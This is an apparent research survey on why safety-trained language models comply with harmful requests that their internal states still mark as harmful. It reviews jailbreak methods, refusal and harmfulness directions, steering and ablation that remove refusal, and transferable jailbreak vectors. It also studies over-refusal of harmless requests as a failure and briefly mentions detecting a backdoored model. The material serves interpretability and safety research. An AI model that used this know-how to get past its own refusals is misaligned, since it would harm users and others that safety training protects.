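# The gap between recognizing harm and refusing in language models

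## What refusal is and how a model's internal states are read

Refusal in a chat model means declining to give the help a user asked for. Developers train models to refuse requests whose answers could cause harm, and this training mostly works when the requests are plainly worded. But models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a change to the model, that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

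When a model answers a harmful request, its internal states often show that it registered the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built a classifier that compares a model's internal state at the end of a request with its average state on 100 known harmful requests and on 100 known harmless ones, and labels the request by whichever average is closer. The classifier labelled as harmful 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 Chat 7B had answered, 59.3% of those that Llama 3 Instruct 8B had answered and 54.6% of those that Qwen2 Instruct 7B had answered. The share also depends on the attack. For Llama 2 it was 100% on requests that had got through inside an adversarial prompt template, and 41.6% on requests reworded to persuade.

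In many cases, a model helps with a harmful request even though the information that should lead it to refuse is present internally. Researchers call this harm *recognition* without refusal. Recognition here means only that the model has an internal state that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, regardless of how it responds, and does not imply understanding.

### How models learn to refuse, and what gets past the training

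Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and most of its refusing comes from this stage. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. They also use preference training, in which people or another AI system compare possible answers and the model shifts towards the ones they prefer. The mix differs between developers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) classifies the Qwen and Yi chat models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization.

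Models usually learn to refuse in stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and researchers commonly measure refusal by searching answers for these phrases. This method is easy but crude, because it doesn't distinguish between harmful, harmless and gibberish answers that lack a stock phrase. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

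The main kinds of jailbreak differ in what they change:

- An adversarial suffix is a string of optimized tokens that follows the request.
- Persuasion rewords the request so that granting it seems reasonable.
- Roleplay gives the model a persona or a fictional setting.
- Obfuscation disguises the request, for example as a programming task.
- A prefill fixes the first words of the model's answer before the model generates the rest.
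- Retraining alters the model itself, by further fine-tuning on examples of compliance.

### The residual stream and the chat template

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own result to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer ℓ as

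$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector on its own, and takes as its input $h'_\ell$, the vector after attention has added its share. The running vector is the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far, which is why researchers can ask what a given layer contributed, or change the vector at one point and let the rest of the computation proceed.

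Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its internal state cannot depend on anything that follows it. The state at the last token of a request can therefore carry information about the whole request. The forced words of a prefill come after the request, so they cannot change the states at the request's tokens, including any recognition of harm that formed there.

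A chat model receives the user's message inside a *chat template*, a fixed frame of special markers that show where the message starts and ends and where the assistant's answer should begin. Researchers call the markers that come after the request post-instruction tokens. The two natural places to read the model's internal states are the last token of the request and the last token before the answer. Both come late enough to reflect the entire request, but only the second also reflects the post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that much of the refusal signal forms while the model processes these tokens.

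### Directions, and why harm and refusal are hard to tell apart

Most of the research on refusal describes internal states by *directions*. The usual recipe is difference in means. Researchers choose a layer and a token position, collect the states $h(x)$ for a set of requests $D^+$ that have some property and a set $D^-$ that lack it, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

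The sets can be small. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and some studies use 32 of each. Researchers score a new request by measuring how far its state points along $v$, often with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

A *harmfulness direction* is computed by comparing a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, usually at the last token of the request. A *refusal direction* should be computed by comparing states that precede refusing with states that precede complying, usually at the last token before the answer. In practice the two comparisons are nearly the same, because a well-trained model refuses almost all plainly harmful requests and answers almost all harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions,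 and its effect on the model's behavior justified the name. Zhao and colleagues point out that several later studies took a direction of this kind to represent harmfulness itself.

The only requests that can separate the two properties are the ones on which the model misbehaves. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort requests into four groups accordingly:

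| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Intended refusal | Harmful compliance: a dissociation if the internal state marks the request as harmful |
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal: a dissociation if the internal state marks the request as harmless | Intended help |

Harmful compliance and over-refusal are the two behaviors that may indicate a *dissociation*, a case in which a model's recognition of harm and its refusal do not match. Behavior alone is not enough to identify one, so the condition in the table must also hold. A model that answers a harmful request may not have registered the harm, in which case recognition and refusal have both failed. Likewise, a model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room because its internal state resembles the state for a harmful question.

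Zhao and colleagues' classifier gives a rough idea of how often over-refusal meets the condition. Among harmless requests that the models refused, it labelled 100% as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. These figures also help interpret the weaker results for harmful requests that the models answered. In Qwen2, the classifier labelled 54.6% of those requests as harmful, compared with only 8.4% of the refused harmless ones, so the internal states do separate the two groups, if imperfectly. The classifier missed about two fifths of the harmful requests that Llama 3 answered. These misses could be true failures of recognition or could reflect a badly placed cut-off. Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off at zero for every model, and they note that the right value may lie elsewhere.

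### What a probe, steering, ablation and patching can each show

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal states. A linear probe multiplies the state by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a label. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable at that layer and token, but the model does not necessarily use it. As Barez and colleagues explain, a state may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available and causally used information as well established, though it is easy to overlook when a probe's accuracy is above 90%.

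*Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the model's later layers could use. A powerful probe may extract a property through a computation that the model cannot perform. Success with a suitably simple probe is better evidence that the later layers could use the property, though it doesn't show that they do. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too weak or may be designed for the wrong format. Researchers have often taken a low score to mean that the property is missing, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records.

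A probe can also succeed by learning the wrong property. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed that harmfulness probes do poorly on requests unlike their training data. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as the probes, and controlled experiments traced the probes' success to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. This is a serious problem for equating a probe's output with harm recognition. The standard safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. This catches a probe flexible enough to fit even random labels, but not one that has learned to detect the word "kill" instead of harm. Addressing that problem requires harmful and harmless requests that share the same vocabulary and form.

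Probes can still be useful as alarms, for which it may be enough to detect that information is present in a model's internal states. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden trigger that switched it to unwanted behavior. A linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% would be chance), even though no one had explained the mechanism. Explaining why a model refuses requires more evidence, which researchers get by intervening on its internal states.

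In *steering*, they add a direction to the residual stream while the model runs,

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and watch how behavior changes. A consistent change is evidence that states along $v$ influence the behavior. It is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily produces that behavior, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of requests may also fail on another. With refusal there is a further ambiguity. If steering makes a model decline a harmless request, the added vector may have made the request register as harmful, or it may have triggered the refusal with no change in how harmful the request registers.

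In *ablation*, researchers instead delete a piece of information from the state and check whether the behavior changes. If it does, the behavior depended on the deleted information or on something removed along with it, since deletion usually removes other information too. The information may still matter even if the behavior stays the same, because models often store it in more than one place.

*Interchange patching* uses two runs of the same model. Researchers copy part of the internal state from a donor run, say on a harmful request, into a recipient run on a harmless one, and let the recipient run continue. With $M$ as a measure of behavior, such as the model's preference for a refusing over a complying first word, the effect is

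$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A value near 1 means that copying that part was enough to reproduce the donor's behavior, and a value near 0 means that it made little difference. The ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the two original runs behave alike. The method is appealing because the model itself produced the copied values. But the result depends on which layer, token and part of the state the researchers copied, so a null result at one location is weak evidence about the others.

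### From a single refusal direction to several

The best-known claim about refusal comes from intervention experiments. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction on which refusal depended. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) revised this claim after finding several refusal directions that act independently of one another, as well as multi-dimensional cones, which are regions in which every direction affects refusal.

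Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, which ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, though the manner of refusing varied from citing a policy to asking for missing details. These similar effects help explain why a single direction could seem to account for refusal completely. A direction can control whether a model refuses without capturing everything that goes into the decision, so "the refusal direction" is best understood as one of several directions that can be used to control refusal.

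### Three views of the gap

When a model complies with a harmful request, it may have recognized the harm but failed to refuse, or the jailbreak may have weakened the recognition itself. Zhao and colleagues support the first explanation with evidence that models represent harmfulness along a direction separate from refusal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) reports evidence for the second. In the open model Vicuna 13B, the internal states for requests with an effective jailbreak resembled the harmfulness direction much less than those for the same kind of request without one. Both explanations can hold, depending on the attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in the request intact, while an attack by rewording suppressed the harm signal.

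The remaining view concerns generalization more than attacks. On this view, once training has linked refusal to a shared representation of harm, the model should refuse any request it represents in the same way, including kinds of request that the training never covered.

The three views differ on whether representing a new request like the training examples is enough for the trained refusal to carry over to it. The generalization view requires that it is enough. If recognition can survive intact while refusal fails, then it is not always enough, and something besides the harm representation determines whether the model refuses. The view that jailbreaks weaken recognition is compatible with it being enough, since a jailbroken request would then escape refusal because the model no longer represents it like the training examples. There is one reason to doubt that it is enough. *Refusal Reads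 Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-3, the representation of moral content forms during pretraining and the refusal decision only in post-training, so training has to build the link between them.

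## The view that recognition survives and refusal fails on its own

On this view, a jailbroken model still internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the attack acts later and stops that recognition from leading to a refusal. The view requires harm and refusal to be separate internal states, so that one can change without the other. It also requires jailbreaks and retraining to leave the harm state mostly unchanged. Experiments on a few small models support the separation fairly well, but whether recognition survives depends on the attack.

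### Early evidence from Vicuna and JBShield

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tested whether a model complies under attack because the attack makes a harmful request look safe to it. They ran 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions through Vicuna 13B, subtracted the internal states in pairs and found the axis along which the differences varied most. Position on this axis distinguished harmful instructions from benign ones with over 90% accuracy, even when they added a hand-written jailbreak or an adversarial suffix. Yet the model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 65% with the jailbreak and to 16% with the suffix.

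They concluded that something other than a failure to register harm must explain the compliance. But the harmful instructions came from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. The axis may partly reflect the difference in style between the two sources. Also, an accuracy above 90% means only that the two groups remained distinguishable. Harmful requests could have registered less strongly than before and still been classified correctly.

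Another experiment in the same work complicates this view. When Zou and colleagues amplified the harmfulness signal while the model processed its input, the refusal rate for harmful instructions with the suffix rose from 16% to 83%. The model still followed 92% of benign instructions. It is unclear why amplifying the signal would help so much if recognition was already fully intact. The suffix may have raised the amount of harm signal needed for a refusal, or it may have weakened the signal somewhat, which would be a partial failure of recognition.

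In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to nine attacks and five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each attack, they compared the states for jailbreak prompts with those for benign prompts and called the main difference the toxic concept. They also compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful prompts and called that difference the jailbreak concept. To interpret each concept, they listed the vocabulary words that the concept most favored as output.

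For plain harmful prompts in Mistral 7B, the list included "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". For several attacks, the list for the toxic concept was similar, while the list for the jailbreak concept included words such as "sure", "yes" and "understood". Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that the model recognizes the harm in jailbreak prompts but the jailbreak concept overrides that recognition.

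Their word lists support this unevenly. The main results come from one layer of Mistral 7B, where warning words appear for only four of the nine attacks. Prompts that users had shared online produced "understood" and "received". Prompts in an encoding or a rare language produced words about the disguise, such as "decode" and "translate", alongside an apology. For one attack that only hints at the harmful request, the list was mostly fragments with no clear meaning. The method makes such results likely, because the toxic concept can pick up anything that distinguishes jailbreak prompts from benign ones, including the disguise.

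Models use "sorry" and "unfortunately" when they refuse, so an axis that favors these words may track refusal as much as harm. To show that recognition survives while refusal fails, researchers needed a separate internal measure of each.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that when they left out the chat template's post-instruction tokens, their three models refused far fewer harmful requests, although these tokens add nothing to the request itself. They therefore compared what the model's state encodes at the last token of the request and at the last token of the prompt.

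They used the four groups of requests that result from crossing harmful and harmless with refused and answered. At each layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, they averaged the states for refused harmful requests, $\mu^{\text{ref-harm}}$, and for answered harmless ones, $\mu^{\text{ans-safe}}$. They then measured which average a misbehaving request was closer to:

$$s_\ell(h) = \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{\text{ref-harm}}_{\ell,t}\right) - \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{\text{ans-safe}}_{\ell,t}\right).$$

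A positive value groups the request with the refused harmful ones. A harmful request that the model answers could have a positive or negative value, since it is harmful like the requests in one group but answered like those in the other. The same is true of a harmless request that the model refuses, which also has one feature in common with each group.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the models answered clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that they refused clustered with other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused them. The refusal signal there appeared in early layers in the newer models but only in later layers in Llama 2, which Zhao and colleagues suspect is due to Llama 2's limited capabilities. They also checked the tokens in between and two tokens before the end of the request.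 The last token of the request was the only one where answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests both clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

The choice of data makes one part of this result less certain. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in the two benchmarks that supplied the refused harmful requests. To find enough harmful requests that the models answered, the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risky request, including some that models often answer. Those requests may be milder. If so, their similarity to harmless requests at the end of the prompt could partly reflect their content. Milder content would less easily explain why a single request falls on the harmful side at one token and on the harmless side at another.

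### Two scores for the same request

To make that comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every request two scores, each averaged over all $L$ layers. The harmfulness score uses the state $h^{\text{inst}}$ at the last token of the request:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^{\text{inst}}_\ell, \mu^{\text{harmful}}_\ell\right) - \cos\!\left(h^{\text{inst}}_\ell, \mu^{\text{harmless}}_\ell\right)\right].$$

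The refusal score uses the state $h^{\text{post}}$ at the last token of the prompt:

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^{\text{post}}_\ell, \mu^{\text{refuse}}_\ell\right) - \cos\!\left(h^{\text{post}}_\ell, \mu^{\text{accept}}_\ell\right)\right].$$

They call these scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal, but the word only labels a geometric comparison. A positive harmfulness score doesn't mean the model holds a view about the request, or that any later layer uses the comparison. Averaging across layers could also hide cases where a request looks harmful in some layers and harmless in others.

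The cut-off at zero is also a convention, and its position depends on which examples the researchers averaged. Using different examples could move a request near the cut-off to the other side without any change in how the model processes it. The scores are therefore more informative for comparing groups of requests than for classifying individual ones.

In Llama 2, the two scores rose together for requests that the model handled correctly, as one would expect if harm normally leads to refusal, which is compatible with the view. The pattern broke for requests that the model handled incorrectly, because their harmfulness scores often matched their content and not the model's response.

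These over-refused requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. Zhao and colleagues suggest that surface features of the wording can trigger a refusal even when the request registers as harmless. Such refusals considerably strengthen the case that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. If a model refused only when its harm signal passed a threshold, it might still answer a harmful request whose signal fell just short, but it should not refuse requests that score as harmless.

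### Two directions that both cause refusal

Because a score can only describe a model's states, Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness and refusal directions to test what the states do. The cosine similarity between the two directions was low, averaging around 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the average similarity to the refusal direction was 0.57 for the states of new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for the states of requests that it accepted.

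The low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from nearly the same comparison of requests and differ mainly in the token at which the researchers read the model's state. A model may well encode the same information differently at the end of a request and at the end of a template. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* later reported a similarity of only 0.16 between the harm direction and the refusal direction read further on in OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. At the request token, the similarity was 0.977 because the examples behind the two directions overlapped. To settle whether the directions represent different things, researchers have to add them to the model and observe what happens.

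Zhao and colleagues found that both directions can cause refusal when added to the states of harmless requests that the models would normally answer. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in 94% of cases at layer nine, its best layer, and the refusal direction caused them in 100% at layer eleven. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

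They suggest that the models base refusal on harmfulness but that the harm signal alone is sometimes insufficient. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a more extreme case. It separates a recognition axis from an execution axis and finds that once the heads responsible for execution are disabled, even greatly amplifying the recognition signal restores no refusals. This supports the view, because it means a model could register harm strongly and still comply.

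But the 94% figure doesn't show whether the harmfulness direction made the model represent the requests as harmful or triggered refusals directly. Ordinary requests can't distinguish these explanations, because the model would refuse in either case.

### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion task so that harm and refusal would lead to opposite answers. They present a request as something a user wants and then ask the model whether the request could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

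Suppose the request is how to kill the lights in my room. Without steering, the model should answer "No", because the request is harmless. If the researchers add a direction that makes the request register as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If they add one that only makes the model more likely to produce words of refusal, the answer should remain "No", which is itself a word of refusal. Both directions produced a refusal when the model was simply asked for help, but here they should lead to different answers.

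In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed the answers to harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", and the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The researchers also subtracted the directions and tried harmful requests, with these typical results:

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | "Certainly" |
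| Harmless | Refusal direction added | "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | "Certainly" |

When the refusal direction leaves "No" unchanged, it might have no effect in this task. The fourth row rules this out, because subtracting the direction changes the answer. The change is also not what a harm signal would produce. Subtracting harm from a question about the lights should leave the answer at "No", whereas subtracting a tendency to say "No" should make "Certainly" more likely.

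The task provides stronger evidence about harm than about refusal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a model that says "No" here is answering the question, not declining to do anything. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction brings out words associated with refusal, and what those words mean depends on the context. They left open whether models represent the act of declining at all, or whether refusal, for a model, is just producing such words. The objection does not undermine the result for the harmfulness direction, because a tendency to produce words of refusal would not turn "No" into "Certainly".

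The comparison between the directions was also imperfect because the researchers applied them to different parts of the input. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to the whole input. The refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the request, which fits the idea that refusal forms late in the prompt. They also varied the wording of the question between models, because small models sometimes responded to the original request instead. Llama 3, with its own wording, gave results consistent with those for Qwen2.

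The same task showed that the harmfulness signal differs between categories of risk. For Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for the other categories, while the refusal direction for that category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. They then took harmful requests from this category and subtracted various harmfulness directions. At the best layer, the category's own direction and the one for adult content each changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for an average over all categories and 32% for the political campaigning direction.

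So Qwen2 seems to refuse in much the same way whatever the harm, but to represent different kinds of harm differently. This is further evidence that the two signals are distinct. It also makes "the harmfulness direction" less precise than the name suggests, since a single average may miss much of what the model represents about a particular kind of harm.

### Which jailbreaks leave recognition in place

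Because recognition and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could remove refusal without affecting recognition. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing harmfulness and refusal scores for jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, adversarial prompt templates or persuasion. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

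A plausible reason is that persuasion rewrites the request. A suffix or a template leaves the original wording in the prompt, where the model can still process it, but a persuasive version may present the same goal as research or education, which makes the text look more like a harmless request. In such cases recognition has failed, at least by this measure, and the view doesn't apply.

The pattern also varies between models. Among prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3, the harmfulness score was positive for 100% of templates, 91% of suffixes and 65% of persuasive requests. In Qwen2 it was positive for 100% of suffixes and 75% of persuasive requests, but for only 53.5% of templates. Templates had the highest rate of the three in Llama 3 and the lowest in Qwen2, so a type of jailbreak that spares recognition in one model may not do so in another. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026)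 reports that harm can also stay readable while refusal collapses under prefill attacks.

Zhao and colleagues also answer some of the evidence that jailbreaks weaken recognition. Several earlier studies found that the internal states for successful jailbreak prompts resemble those for harmless requests, and concluded that the model no longer registered the harm. According to Zhao and colleagues, those studies read the states at the last token of the prompt. If that token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse, the resemblance may show only that the model is about to answer. This is a good reply for suffixes and templates. It doesn't explain the evidence from persuasion, where the harmfulness score can drop at the last token of the request, which is where the model encodes harm on their account.

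### Retraining leaves both signals in place

Recognition also appears to survive retraining, even though retraining changes the model itself. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their harmfulness scores on such requests hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used.

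This is probably the best evidence for the view among the cases they studied, because the wording of the requests stays the same before and after retraining. With a jailbreak prompt, the extra text may have changed what the model registered. Here only the model changed, and it went from refusing to complying while its harmfulness score barely changed. However, the training objective covered only the answers, so it didn't directly train the model to represent the requests differently. Training that did so might have a different effect.

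An experiment in an appendix to the work suggests that fine-tuning did not fully erase the refusal signal, so the obvious interpretation, that it erased this signal and spared the harm signal, is wrong or at least incomplete. The researchers measured the difference between the model's states at the last prompt token for harmful requests it now accepted and for harmless requests it accepted. If the refusal signal had disappeared, this difference should have had little to do with refusal. But when they added it to the model's states for new harmless requests, the model still refused at high rates, close to those produced by the original refusal direction. The effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

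A retrained model can therefore answer a harmful request while its states carry a harm signal at the end of the request and at least part of a refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The failure must occur later. The remaining refusal signal may be too weak to have its usual effect, since the direction of a difference is little evidence of its size. Or the model may have learned to begin its answer differently despite the signal.

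In both cases the model still recognizes harm, as the view requires, but "refusal fails on its own" covers at least two different failures. Suffixes and templates seem to prevent much of the refusal signal from forming, while retraining seems to leave much of it in place but stop it from affecting the answer. A defense that restored the signal might therefore work against a suffix but do little for a retrained model.

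### How well the result holds in other models

The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that a language model can encode harmfulness separately from refusal. They don't claim that this separation holds in larger models, and they didn't trace how individual layers or neurons produce it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* provides a partial check in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers. The harm direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, with the two group averages about five standard deviations apart. This extends the finding to a somewhat larger and newer kind of model, but it shows only that researchers can read the difference from the model's states.

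The causal result has held up less consistently. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's replies in a version of the inversion task. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but in a stricter test that matched steering strength and used random directions as a control, it reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe" instead.

The failure in Llama 3.1 should lower confidence in Zhao and colleagues' result for Llama 3, a closely related model. It doesn't refute that result, because the model and the steering both differed. For now, the causal evidence for a separate harm signal is strongest in the Qwen models.

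## The view that successful jailbreaks weaken recognition itself

A model may comply with a harmful request because the jailbreak made the request register as less harmful. On this view, refusal still depends on the harm signal in the usual way, but too little of that signal remains to trigger a refusal. A more skeptical version is that the probes and directions said to track harm mostly track wording. If so, the evidence that recognition survives a jailbreak is much weaker than it looks.

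### Successful attacks move a prompt towards harmless ones

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed attempts of the same kind. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar format and length through four open chat models. They took the last layer's states at the last input token, kept the two dimensions that varied most, and drew a line from the center of the harmful group to the center of the harmless one. They measured how far along this line three attacks moved requests from AdvBench. One attack added an optimized suffix, one evolved the whole prompt automatically, and one had a second language model rewrite the request.

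In Llama 2 7B, the plain requests lay 85.0 units from the harmless center, failed suffix attempts 72.6, and successful ones 45.5. Both groups of attempts carried a suffix, so the presence of odd text at the end of the prompt cannot explain the difference. In Llama 3 8B, however, the distances for failed and successful attempts were nearly the same, at 41.7 and 39.4. In Gemma 7B, successful rewrites lay slightly further from the harmless center than failed ones, but the model's states barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the first place.

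Lin and colleagues also changed the suffix attack to aim for this movement, and its success rate against Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%, so the movement seems to help attacks succeed. But the last layer's state at the last input token also determines the first word of the answer, so the movement may reflect only that the model is about to comply. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports a similar shift for seven attacks on Llama and Vicuna models, and attributes it to stronger components for affirmative answers and weaker ones for refusal, which sounds more like a change in refusal than in recognition.

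### What 25 kinds of jailbreak have in common

The broadest evidence for the view comes from Ball and colleagues (EACL 2026), who tested 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two sizes of Vicuna. For each kind that worked, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average change that adding the jailbreak makes to the model's middle-layer state at the end of the instruction.

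The vectors for different jailbreaks resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and a vector from one kind of jailbreak often worked against other kinds. Ball and colleagues reran successful jailbreak prompts while subtracting a vector, often one from an unrelated kind of jailbreak. Whichever vector they subtracted, at most 14% of the attacks still succeeded in any model, averaged across the jailbreaks tested, and at most 0.5% did in Qwen. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, 57% to 71% still succeeded. Even the vector from optimized suffixes, which are gibberish and differ from prompt to prompt, stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

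Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. In Vicuna 13B, it produced harmful answers in 34% to 83% of cases, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random one. So these jailbreaks share an internal component that influences whether the model complies. The transfer does not show whether that component is a loss of harm signal or a loss of refusal signal, because either would transfer between attacks if they shared it.

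Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from pairs of requests. In each pair, ChatGPT had rewritten a harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure. This makes the direction less sensitive to vocabulary than one built from two unrelated datasets. When a harmful request was given without a jailbreak, the similarity between the model's activations and this direction rose sharply towards the end of the instruction. With a successful jailbreak, the similarity at the end was substantially lower. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

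The size of the reduction in the harm signal did not predict how well an attack worked. Hiding the request among poem-writing tasks lowered the signal more than almost any other jailbreak, but succeeded against Vicuna 13B only 33% of the time. An evil-persona jailbreak lowered it less in Qwen and succeeded 97% of the time. If loss of recognition were the whole explanation, the jailbreaks that reduced the signal most should generally have worked best. A jailbreak may fail for other reasons, such as a confusing format, so the poem result is only weak evidence against the view. The persona result is stronger evidence because that attack usually succeeded despite a smaller reduction. Ball and colleagues accept that weakened recognition may not be the only mechanism. They describe their evidence as correlational and suggest that pressure to follow instructions may sometimes override a harm signal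 that is still fairly strong.

### How far the objection about token position goes

Ball and colleagues mainly measured the model's state at a tag that marks the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues' objection, that a state read at the end of the prompt reflects refusal more than harm, applies to this measurement. Ball and colleagues knew about the problem because Arditi and colleagues had linked the state at this tag to refusal, so they built a second harmfulness direction from the average state over all the instruction's tokens.

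With this second direction, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but the overall conclusion was similar. Some of the original effect was therefore probably a loss of refusal signal. It is hard to say how much of the rest reflects harm, because an average over all tokens still includes the tag and the tokens near it.

The objection explains how the measured signal could fall while recognition stayed intact, but it isn't evidence that this happened. To find out, researchers have to read the model's state at the request itself, where even Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes removed the harm signal.

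### Small changes that restore refusal

Averages over many prompts can hide why a particular jailbreak worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a single successful jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, compares the model's states on a jailbreak prompt with its states on the original request, which it had refused.

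LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into many directions, each ideally tied to one recognizable concept. It then moves the jailbreak's state at one token towards the original's state, but only along one of these directions. Trying every combination of token and direction would take too long, so it estimates the effect of each change from a gradient:

$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\right]\,(h_{o,i'} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v.$$

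Here $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's predictions for the first word of its answer to the original and to the jailbreak, and KL measures how much the two predictions differ. $h_{j,i}$ is the state at token $i$ of the jailbreak, and $h_{o,i'}$ is the state at the matching token of the original. The first bracket estimates how the difference in predictions responds to moving along $v$, and the rest of the formula is the distance to move. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates and repeats.

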